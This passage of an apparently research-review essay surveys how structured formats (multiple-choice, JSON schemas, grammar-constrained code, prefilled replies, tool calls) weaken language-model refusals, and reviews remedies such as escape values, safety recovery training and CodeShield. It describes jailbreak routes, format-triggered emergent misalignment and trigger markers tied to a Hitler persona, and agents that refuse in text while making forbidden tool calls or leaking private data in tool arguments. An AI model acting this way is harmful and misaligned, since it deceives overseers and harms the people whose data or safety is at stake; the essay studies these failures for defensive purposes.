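The simplest remedy in *When Choices Become Risks* was to add a fifth answer that let the model refuse, the multiple-choice equivalent of an escape value. It worked very well on five of the six models tested. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of choosing harmful answers fell from 96.7% to 6.7% and Qwen3-Max's from 66.0% to 1.0%, even though every harmful answer was still on the list. The competing-objectives explanation would predict an effect this large.

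Llama 3.1 8B was the exception. It picked the refusal answer in only 2.0% of cases, refused in its own words in 33.3%, and gave a harmful reply in the remaining 64.7%. The small models in *PhantomFill* also tended to ignore escape values, so developers who use small models should test this remedy before relying on it.

A safety preamble, a general instruction to put safety first, lowered GPT-4o's rate from 34.3% to 1.3%, the same drop that the refusal answer produced. It can help a developer who can't change the form, but the published figures cover only GPT-4o. They also don't show whether the preamble made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions, an obvious risk of such an instruction.

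Reasoning before answering helped much less. In the fifth format, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.7% of the Chinese questions when it reasoned first and 96.0% when it didn't. In English, reasoning made no real difference in that format, and in one of the looser formats it raised compliance from 23.0% to 55.7%. Góral and colleagues had found that reasoning made models much more likely to notice that all the listed answers to a sum were wrong, since working through a sum exposes a false answer. With a harmful question, reasoning may just help the model decide which harmful answer fits best.

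The last remedy was a small training pilot on Llama 3.1 8B, the model that had ignored the refusal answer. Because training on refusals alone had made it overcautious, the researchers combined 210 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal, with 210 harmless ones in the same layout. On 60 new harmful questions, the compliance rate fell from 65.0% to zero. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%. With only 60 harmful test questions, the true compliance rate could be around 5%. Those questions were in Chinese and used the same format as the training examples, so the pilot doesn't show whether the model would also refuse in English or in a JSON form.

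## Experiments that change training or look inside the model

The small training pilot in *When Choices Become Risks* restored one model's refusals in one multiple-choice layout. Such a repair is more likely to carry over to other layouts if models learn from safety training to avoid harmful content wherever it appears than if they mostly learn to start certain replies with "I'm sorry".

### Refusal in the first few words

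Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the chat models that their developers had made from them. They collected 330 harmful requests and a compliant answer to each. At every position in an answer, they gave both versions of a model the request and the answer so far, and measured how much the two predictions for the next token differed. Their measure was the KL divergence:

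D = Σ p_chat(t) × log(p_chat(t) / p_base(t))

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and D is 0 when the two predictions are identical. As an example with invented numbers, suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95 and the pretrained model gives it 0.05, D is about 2.65.

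The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had started, the chat models continued it much as the pretrained models did.

Qi and colleagues also gave the pretrained models the opening words of a refusal and let them write the rest. Without these words, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. The rate fell to 14.4% when its reply started with "I apologize" and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the same openings lowered the rate from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%. Neither model had been through safety training, so this was ordinary document continuation. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely, and the chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

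Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, there are few harmful openings to penalize.

The remedy was to train on the missing cases. Qi and colleagues built 256 "safety recovery examples", each of which contained a harmful request, the first k tokens of a harmful answer and then a refusal. Half the time k was 0, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They minimized the average of this loss:

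0.2 × [−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of a harmful answer)] + 0.8 × [−log p(usual reply | ordinary request)]

The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were. After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful answer in 2.8% of cases when given the first five tokens, down from 42.1%. When given 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. In a test of general helpfulness, judges preferred its replies to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8% before the training.

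These examples interrupted a harmful answer, whereas a JSON reply that has only opened a brace contains nothing harmful yet. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training can teach a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer than that it can make refusal independent of format. No matter how well a model learns to refuse, it can't express a refusal in a schema that has no valid way to decline.

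Developers can also weaken a chat model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of their own task. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a data set of database queries, and the rate at which it complied with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 15.4%, although the data contained nothing harmful. Fine-tuning it to summarize conversations raised the rate to 23.4%. The rate for Gemma's chat model hardly changed, going from 1.8% to at most 2.9%.

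To prevent this, they limited how far fine-tuning could move the first five tokens of a reply. Their method multiplies the training signal for each token by a weight:

w = 2σ(−βd)

Here d is how much the log probability of the token has risen since fine-tuning began, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strict the limit is. The weight starts at 1. If a token has become ten times as likely, the weight drops to about 0.02 with β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, but only to 0.89 with β = 0.1, the setting from the sixth token on. With this limit, the model trained on database queries had a harmful compliance rate of 3.2%, and its score on the queries was 98.5% instead of 99.1%. On grade-school math, Llama's score fell further, from 41.7% without the limit to 37.4% with it.

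In later work, the staged training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm get clearer as a harmful reply gets longer, but show up mainly at the special tokens that open an assistant turn. When the researchers inserted those tokens partway through a reply, they could read the signal far better there than at the last word the model had written. This fits the idea that the chat format itself helps bring out the assistant's training.

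The weakness persists in recent models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested eight commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and lists letting users set the start of a reply as a safety risk.

### Stock openings and false refusals

A model that has learned to answer risky-sounding questions with a fixed opening, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", may also refuse harmless ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. To find the cause, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the replies in a safety data set into the refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason, which explains what is wrong with the request.

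The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the layout of the safety replies. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then answered harmless questions that sound harmful, and how often it complied with truly harmful ones. The two figures in each pair come from separate test sets.

| What the safety replies contained | Harmless questions answered (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
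|---|---|---|
| A refusal statement, then the reason | 39 and 41 | 2 and 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then the reason | 44 and 46 | 2 and 4 |
| Only a refusal statement | 48 and 44 | 3 and 2 |
| One of 15 differently worded statements, then the reason | 55 and 55 | 2 and 2 |
| The reason, then a refusal statement at the end | 60 and 54 | 2 and 4 |
| Only the reason | 71 and 60 | 2 and 6 |
| Only the reason, rewritten to name the requested action | 80 and 72 | 4 and 5 |

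Dropping the refusal statement made the model answer harmless questions much more often, but it also gave a few more harmful replies on one test set. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with harmful compliance rising from 1% to 4% on one set and from zero to 6% on the other. On four tests with requests designed to get around refusals, models trained only on reasons did as well as those also trained on refusal statements.

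The "Thank you for asking!" row is the most informative, because the phrase has nothing to do with refusing but still did nearly as much damage as an apology. This is probably because it appeared only in replies to harmful requests, so the model could learn to link risky words in a question to a fixed opening, regardless of what the question was about.

Kim and Kim tested this link by adding refusal statements only to replies about one risky word at a time. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the shares for the other four words mostly changed little. With only 50 questions per word, that drop is a difference of eight answers. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36% when the statements went with that word, but it also fell to 42% when they went with any of the others, which weakens the evidence that the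 drop depended on the word.

Training on reasons could also help with structured output. A model that can decline without a stock phrase should be less affected when a format leaves no room for one, and it could give its reason in a text field, though not in an enum. Kim and Kim tested free-form replies, so this remains a guess.

### Layouts as cues in the training data

Models also pick up such links from training data unrelated to safety. Developers assemble training data from many collections, each with its own typical layout, and a model can learn to treat the layout as a sign of what kind of reply to give. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several cases in Tülu 3, whose developers published all the data they used to turn Llama 3.1 into an assistant.

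One collection of math problems made up 6.8% of the examples in Tülu 3's supervised training. LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, appeared in 23% of its problems, compared with 0.07% in the other math collections, and 65% of its answers used a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it has to make up the results of such code. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX markup to ordinary math problems without changing their meaning, the model used the Python module 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because many of the made-up results were wrong. Later reinforcement learning on math problems did not remove this behavior.

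They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and a "Context:" label. Those exercises usually require a one-word answer. The rewritten questions didn't, but Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, gave answers about as long as before and lost little accuracy. Tülu 3's training data is therefore a probable cause of this format steering. The result suggests that some of the accuracy lost in experiments on ordinary tasks comes from layouts that models associate with short answers.

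In both cases, the evidence for the cause is that the data matches the behavior. Murray and colleagues tested the cause of a different behavior directly, by retraining models. In about 250 training examples, the response corrected a false claim in a question such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and Tülu 3 had learned to deny true claims in the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those examples, or balancing them with others that confirmed true claims, reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. The pilot in *When Choices Become Risks* needed the same kind of balance.

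### Misaligned answers that return with the format

The same kind of learning can tie much worse behavior to a layout. In 2025, Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. In their main example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user also praised dictators, lied about facts and gave dangerous advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that after this training, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked a coding context. Layouts that resembled the training data, such as Python templates, had this effect.

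Dubiński and colleagues tested whether common remedies remove the misalignment or only limit it to such contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. A developer who tested the models only in chat would have concluded that they were safe. When a system prompt told the models to write their answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rates were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

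The system prompt in this test also mentioned code, so its effect may come partly from the subject, not just the layout. Cues with no special layout can also work. Models trained on recipes that were dangerous only when they contained fish gave some misaligned answers to questions about fishing trips but none to the same questions about road trips.

Dubiński and colleagues also used an earlier data set that better isolates the effect of layout. In it, 90 answers fit the biography of Adolf Hitler, and each of their questions asked for the answer between a start marker and an end marker. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary. After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for the markers. When one did, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the open questions. The markers have no meaning of their own, so the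 model must have learned what they signaled from the examples.

Further training on good examples greatly reduces misalignment but may not eliminate it. After GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on insecure code, training on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced its misalignment rate with the Python layout to 0.41%. That was far below its earlier rate but about ten times the rate in ordinary chat. A tester could easily miss an effect this small, especially without knowing which layout to try.

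Safety training on chat may be less effective for models that act through tools. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training with chat-like prompts removed the resulting misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests that required carrying out tasks.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each token on the way to its prediction. The fine-tuning shifted them in similar ways for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions, which may help explain why the bad behavior spreads. But the misalignment varied between questions, and a question's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how the model would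 answer it afterward.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

Refusal rates can't show whether a format keeps a model from recognizing harm or only from refusing. The model's activations can help, because recognizing harm and refusing may produce different signals in them.

Researchers look for the two signals by running a model on many harmful and harmless requests and subtracting the average activations:

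v = mean(activations on harmful requests) − mean(activations on harmless requests)

Scaling v to length 1 gives a direction, and projecting a new request's activations onto it shows how strongly the signal is present. The signal depends on which token the researcher reads the activations from. At the last token of the user's request, the difference mostly tracks whether the request is harmful, while at the chat-template tokens between the request and the reply, it tracks whether the model is going to refuse.

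Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested the distinction between harmfulness and refusal by adding the direction for each to the activations of models reading harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction could make a model interpret a harmless request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request.

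Other studies broadly agree that the harmfulness and refusal signals are at least partly separate, but the details vary between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examined four models. Refusals depended on harmfulness in two and on broader moral content in a third, while the evidence for the fourth was unclear. Adding the harm direction reversed 33% of one Qwen model's judgments. A similar result for Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with a random one. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the harmfulness signal stayed clearer than the refusal signal over long conversations designed to wear down a model's refusals.

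In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B for harmful requests written in plain words and in three disguises. Giving the model a role to play weakened the refusal signal, but the harm signal stayed. Tactful rewording removed the harm signal and left the refusal signal in place. Wrapping the request in code weakened both signals until they were almost the same as for a harmless request.

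The harm signal often came back during the reply. For the role-play and the rewording, both signals were strong in the first 32 tokens of the harmful answer, when the model was already complying. For the code-based requests, both signals recovered only partly, so the form of the request seems to have interfered with harm detection as well as refusal. But the code also disguised the content, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the disguise. It also doesn't include a plainly worded request that has to be answered in JSON.

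*Tool Specifications Matter* and the multiple-choice experiments of Epifantsev and colleagues changed the format without disguising the request. Their results suggest that a closed format can affect refusal directly. An experimenter could test whether recognition of harm stays intact by giving a model the same plainly worded requests with and without a required format, and measuring the signals for harm recognition and refusal each time.

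Chua and colleagues used their findings to design a training method that links the two signals. For each harmful request, it minimizes

max(0, m − a_harm) + max(0, m − a_refusal)

where a_harm and a_refusal measure how closely the activations line up with each direction, and m is a target level. The loss is zero only when both signals reach the target. For harmless requests, the method pushes both signals down, and it treats the first 32 tokens of each reply in the same way. The table shows the harmful compliance rate for disguised requests, alongside the results of ordinary supervised training on the same safety data.

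| Model and type of request | Before training (%) | Ordinary refusal training (%) | Linked signals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of four disguises | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code-based only | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, average of four disguises | 63.2 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, code-based only | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |

Ordinary refusal training made the models safer overall but less safe when the request came as code, as mismatched generalization would predict for a form of request that the safety data don't cover. Linking the signals helped only a little with code. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens signals that are already present, and these were almost absent for code-based requests. They suggest including such requests when computing the two directions.

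The method did not make the models overcautious. On one test of harmless questions that sound harmful, Llama's false refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. Adding preference training cut Llama's compliance with code-based requests to 6.0%, but raised false refusals on another test from 7.4% to 19.5%.

### Teaching a model to decline in code

A more direct approach is to teach a model to reply safely in the format where it fails. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) found in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that limiting models' output to valid code raised their harmful compliance rate by more than 30 percentage points on average. They attribute this to safety training that teaches models to refuse only in prose. Their remedy, CodeShield, teaches a model to respond safely in code when it can't use prose.

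CodeShield uses three kinds of reply to each harmful request: a refusal in prose, a piece of harmless code that has nothing to do with the request, and harmful code. The model learns to prefer the refusal to the harmless code, and the harmless code to the harmful code. The training method is direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss for each pair of replies:

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), where s(y) = β log(p_new(y) / p_old(y))

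Here p_old(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities the model gives reply y before and during training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the ratio p_new(y)/p_old(y). The loss falls as this ratio rises for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

The ranking works because masking keeps the relative order of the options a grammar still allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reply is a single token and a model gives a prose refusal a probability of 90%, harmful code 9% and harmless code 1%. If a grammar allows only code, the model can't refuse and writes harmful code 90% of the time. If training swapped the two code probabilities, the model would still refuse 90% of the time in ordinary chat, but under the grammar it would write harmless code 90% of the time. Standard safety training does little to encourage that swap, because it compares refusals with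 harmful replies and never compares one piece of code with another.

The harmless code has to be varied. If the model learns only one safe reply, such as a comment that says it can't help, a grammar that rules out comments will remove that reply and leave the harmful ones. This could happen by accident, or whoever sets the grammar could do it on purpose. Zhang and colleagues saw this weakness in GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which often gave one fixed harmless statement and became less safe when the grammar excluded it. A model that has learned many kinds of harmless program is harder to exploit this way, because a grammar that blocked them all would also block much of what a harmful program needs.

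To build the training data, they gathered 2,000 harmful coding requests and matched each with five random harmless snippets from a public collection of code. Each snippet appears in two comparisons, one with the refusal and one with the harmful code, for a total of 20,000 comparisons. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary programming tasks to preserve their coding ability.

The comparison in the table is with standard preference training, which ranks prose refusals above harmful code and uses no harmless code. The harmful compliance rates are averages over two sets of requests. The last column is the share of ordinary programming problems a model solved on its first try, averaged over two test sets.

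| Model | Training | Harmful compliance, free reply (%) | Harmful compliance, code only (%) | Ordinary problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None added | 28.4 | 83.1 | 68.6 |
| | Standard | 5.4 | 77.4 | 65.4 |
| | CodeShield | 2.1 | 5.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 71.9 | 84.3 | 49.3 |
| | Standard | 34.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| | CodeShield | 22.6 | 5.6 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | None added | 54.5 | 66.7 | 53.7 |
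| | Standard | 9.5 | 46.6 | 45.2 |
| | CodeShield | 4.8 | 7.9 | 46.9 |

The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B are the clearest evidence that refusals learned in prose can fail to carry over to another format. Standard training made the model much safer when it could reply freely but barely changed its behavior when it could write only code. CodeShield reduced harmful compliance to between 5.6% and 7.9% for all three models when the grammar restricted them to code. Qwen2.5-7B became safer in code than in free replies, where it still complied with 22.6% of the requests.

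An automated judge scored the replies and agreed with human reviewers on 87 of 100, which is accurate enough to establish drops this large but not to rank methods that differ by a few points. Zhang and colleagues also had another model revise the grammar up to ten times per request to block the harmless replies. With these revisions, the highest harmful compliance rate on either set of requests was 12.6%, so variety protects well but not perfectly. In a separate test on the two Qwen models, using more harmless snippets per request tended to improve safety and barely changed coding ability.

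CodeShield's effect on usefulness varied by model. On ordinary programming exercises, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell by 1.7 points, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose by 2.2, probably because of the added programming tasks. Llama 3 8B's score fell by 6.8 points, which is a lot for a developer who needs a coding assistant, though standard training lowered it even more. These exercises don't test whether CodeShield also makes a model withhold help with legitimate security work, where requests may resemble harmful ones.

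The scores don't capture another drawback. Under the grammar, a model trained with CodeShield declines by writing a working but unrelated program, with nothing to mark it as a refusal. This is safe when the request is harmful, but if the model misjudges a harmless one, the developer's software receives valid code that does the wrong thing. In a JSON form, the model can decline openly by choosing an escape value, so similar training could teach it to rank that value above a harmful or invented one. The training schemas would need to be as varied as CodeShield's code, or the model might learn to decline only in the forms it has seen.

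## Tool calls and deployed products

Developers routinely ask language models for structured output, so format steering can affect people who have never seen a schema. *From Prompts to Templates* (Mao, He and Chen, 2025) studied 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications on GitHub, including projects by Uber and Microsoft. A template is fixed text with gaps that the application fills in for each request, for example with the user's question. About 40% of the templates specified the format or style of the reply, and JSON was the most common format after plain text.

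Of the templates that requested JSON, 36% gave little further detail, 20% also named the fields, and 44% both named and described them. Mao and colleagues tested a few templates in all three versions and had people rate how well GPT-4o's replies matched the template's purpose. The average rating rose from 3.50 out of 5 with a bare request to 4.53 with described fields.

Many templates also listed things to leave out. Some told the model to say so if it didn't know the answer, and others banned any text besides the requested output. Each instruction is sensible alone, but a template with both leaves the model nowhere to admit ignorance unless the output has a field for it. The ban on other text works. On 15 test prompts, Llama 3 70B returned only JSON 6 times without the ban and 15 times with it, while GPT-4o went from 13 to 15. The ban removes needless commentary, but it also removes the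 place where a model would put a warning.

The templates come from a January 2024 snapshot, months before OpenAI released its first models that support enforced schemas, so developers may rely less on such instructions now. The survey also counts templates rather than requests, and a single template in a popular product may run millions of times.

### The same request in chat and with tools

*Tool Specifications Matter* found that describing tools in a schema weakens a model's internal refusal signal, but a weaker signal doesn't necessarily change what the model does.

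*AgentHarm* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how often agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools, refuse harmful tasks. It gives them synthetic tools and compares their refusal rate with how often they refuse chat-only requests. The tasks are in English and need only basic skills, and the user sends only one message.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by testing five models on matched requests. Its 2,304 prompts form sets of three that present the same request as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus adversarial wording. Some requests are harmful and others harmless. With tools available and no adversarial wording, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model.

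Chance may account for part of this. If a model refuses a certain kind of request four times out of five, it will comply with a fifth of the requests it has just refused when someone resends them, even in chat. Sending every chat request twice would measure this effect. But a model would have to refuse very inconsistently to reach 52% by chance.

Gupta also looked for the cause inside the models. In all five, a weaker signal along the refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe case has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Restoring the signal to its level in chat removed only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools rather than by making its calls safer. Pushing the signal higher nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but only at strengths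 that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. The refusal signal therefore explains only part of the difference between chat and tool use.

Tools may weaken refusals partly through the material they add to the conversation. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text on three safety benchmarks and found that they more often failed to refuse when they used tools. The researchers suggest that the original request gradually loses influence as tool results accumulate, and that the model shifts to reporting what the tools found. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals. This remedy doesn't change the format of the tool call, so at least part of the problem probably comes from the length and content of the conversation.

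*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an agent prompt with an instruction to make a tool call, rather than only describe the steps, whenever a tool can do the job. A model that complies more often under this prompt may be responding to the instruction, to the tools or to both. Instructions to pick an answer created the same ambiguity in the multiple-choice experiments.

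The study counts a reply as a refusal only when the model declines because the action is harmful or not allowed. A model without tools will often say it can't send an email or open a file simply because it lacks the ability. Counting those replies as refusals would make chat look safer than it is and overstate the harm from adding tools.

### Refusing in words while acting

A model with tools can also refuse and comply in the same run. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) explains how AgentHarm's scoring allows for this. One judge model scores from 0 to 1 how much of the harmful task the agent completed, and another checks every message for a refusal, because a refusal can come after several tool calls. The average completion score and the refusal rate don't show how often both happened in the same run. If an agent refuses in half its runs and completes the harmful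 task in half, the refusals and completions may have occurred in different runs or in the same ones.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured the overlap in *Mind the GAP*. (Mahajan and colleagues' *Mind the Gap*, which asked models to rank values, is a different paper.) They gave six models mock tools in six settings, such as a pharmaceutical company, a school and a law firm. Each setting had seven scenarios in which the user wanted something forbidden, usually private data. In five, the user tried some technique for getting around refusals, and in the other two the user asked plainly. A program checked each tool call against fixed rules and searched the model's final message for refusal phrases and for private details planted in the test data.

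Every scenario ran with three versions of the system prompt. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. The second added a paragraph telling it to check that an action was authorized before calling a tool and, if the request seemed to break privacy rules, to explain why it couldn't comply. The third told it to call tools first and use all of them. The table gives the results of about 750 runs for each model and prompt.

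| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt (%) | No forbidden call, safety paragraph (%) | No forbidden call, urged to use tools (%) | Refused in text but made a forbidden call, neutral prompt (%) | Made a forbidden call and revealed private data, neutral prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 21 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 4 | 48 |
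| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 4 | 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 8 | 46 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 7 | 57 |

With the neutral prompt, five of the six models made a forbidden call in most runs. Except for GPT-5.2, the models less often refused in text while still making the call. When the prompt urged GPT-5.2 to use tools, it refused in text in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them. A tester who read only the model's messages would have counted those 211 runs as safe.

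Some of these contradictions are less serious than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final message, which comes after all the tool calls, so a model that opened a patient's records and then declined to share them counts as having both refused and acted. Opening the records was forbidden, but sending them to someone would have been worse. The figures also include runs in which the rules blocked forbidden calls. After a block, the model may have just told the user that it couldn't get the data, which would probably have been scored as a refusal.

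The study didn't test the requests in chat without tools, so unlike Gupta's, it can't show that tools made a model less likely to refuse. It does show that the prompt matters a lot, since the safety paragraph raised every model's score, and GPT-5.2's by 42 points. Like an escape value, the paragraph gives the model something acceptable to do instead of completing the task.

Claude's high score came largely from not using tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools rather than following policy better. That may be too harsh, because a model should respond to most of these requests by making no call, and looking only at runs with a tool call leaves out Claude's successful refusals.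 Whether Claude was avoiding tools in general depends on how readily it uses them for legitimate requests.

DeepSeek's improvement when the prompt urged it to use tools is more clearly misleading. It made an average of 1.8 calls per run, down from 3.4, and made none in 35% of runs. Nobody has explained the drop. It did not get much better at distinguishing forbidden calls from permitted ones.

GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced private details with a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" in its text but put the real values into the arguments of a tool call. It evidently could recognize the details as sensitive, so its failure to hide them in the tool call fits mismatched generalization.

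Claude seldom failed, but when it did, it often recognized the problem first. A keyword search found this in 222 of its 254 failures, though nobody measured the search's accuracy. In one run, Claude identified the user's message as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practice, but then requested protected credentials because it reasoned that the tools had their own access controls. They did, and the request failed, but in a product without such controls, the same reasoning would have led Claude to hand over the credentials.

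### How providers let a model out of the schema

A model can't refuse within a strictly enforced schema that has no room for a refusal, so OpenAI and Anthropic both let refusals bypass the schema. OpenAI returns a safety refusal in a separate field called "refusal". Anthropic returns a stop reason of "refusal", and the refusal message takes precedence over the schema. Developers who enforce a grammar on a downloaded model don't have this bypass unless they build it.

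A developer's program has to check for these signals before it reads the data. The table shows what each service reports in four situations.

| What happened | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused for safety reasons | A message in the "refusal" field | A stop reason of "refusal" |
| The reply reached its length limit | A status or finish reason that marks it as incomplete | A stop reason of "max_tokens" |
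| A safety filter or classifier stepped in | A finish reason of "content_filter"; the JSON may be partial | A stop reason of "refusal", with the policy area named (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| The input didn't contain the answer | Nothing, unless the schema or prompt provides for it | Nothing, unless the schema or prompt provides for it |

The last row is the situation in *PhantomFill*, where some models could be honest only by breaking the schema, which left the program with a record it couldn't use. A refusal signal doesn't solve this, because both companies describe it as a response to unsafe requests. OpenAI's warning about invented values when the input is unrelated to the schema still applies, and developers still need escape values.

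Some of Anthropic's schema limits make escape values harder to add. A request can have at most 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null, because these make the grammar take more computation to compile. For schemas that are too complex, Anthropic recommends making fields required where possible. A developer who makes every field required could remove the model's only way to leave a field blank. Adding a value such as "insufficient_evidence" to an enum avoids this problem, since the field still holds only text and doesn't count toward either limit.

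Anthropic's service writes required fields before optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If a developer puts an optional "is there enough evidence?" field at the top, the model will fill it in after the answer, too late to affect it. The field has to be required to stay in front.

Adding a reasoning field is another remedy that may fail. In Fan's experiments, adding one to a short schema restored GPT-4o's accuracy in JSON. But Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and suggests asking for a short explanation instead. Its models can still reason outside the grammar's constraints before they fill in the schema, and developers can't turn this thinking off on Claude Opus 5.5.

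Anthropic has also limited developers' ability to prefill a reply, which means writing its opening words. Claude Mythos Preview and all Claude models from version 4.6 onward reject prefills, and older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 don't accept them when JSON output is enforced. Developers can still put assistant messages earlier in the conversation. For those who used prefills to avoid unnecessary refusals, Anthropic's prompting guide recommends a clear request in the user's message instead, on the grounds that Claude is now much better at judging when to refuse.

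Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 no longer support forced tool calls, which has a similar effect. When a developer could require a call, a model could express doubts only in the call's arguments. Now it can always answer in text. Anthropic doesn't present this as a safety measure. A developer who wants a call has to say in the prompt when the tool applies, which also puts some pressure on the model to act.

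These documents describe how the services are meant to work, but not how well they work in practice. This also applies to Anthropic's statement that Claude keeps its safety properties when it produces structured output.

### Reports from the field

Two reports from November 2026 suggest that structure and prefill still matter outside controlled experiments. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of the research organization FAR.AI report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026) that the open-weight model refused almost all harmful requests when asked directly, but mostly stopped refusing when someone else had written the start of its reply. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a security exercise by the company Quarkslab in which a customer-support assistant wouldn't discuss its inner workings in prose but disclosed internal data in structured form.

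The support assistant shows that the problem can occur in a real product, because a company had built it for its own customers, with its own instructions and tools. It doesn't show how common the problem is, since security testers keep trying until something fails and then write about the failure. The FAR.AI result also doesn't measure how often people prefill replies for bad purposes. To estimate a rate, a company would have to take a random sample of its own traffic and count the structured replies that contain something the model would have withheld in prose. Outside researchers generally don't have access to that traffic.

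### Checking the output

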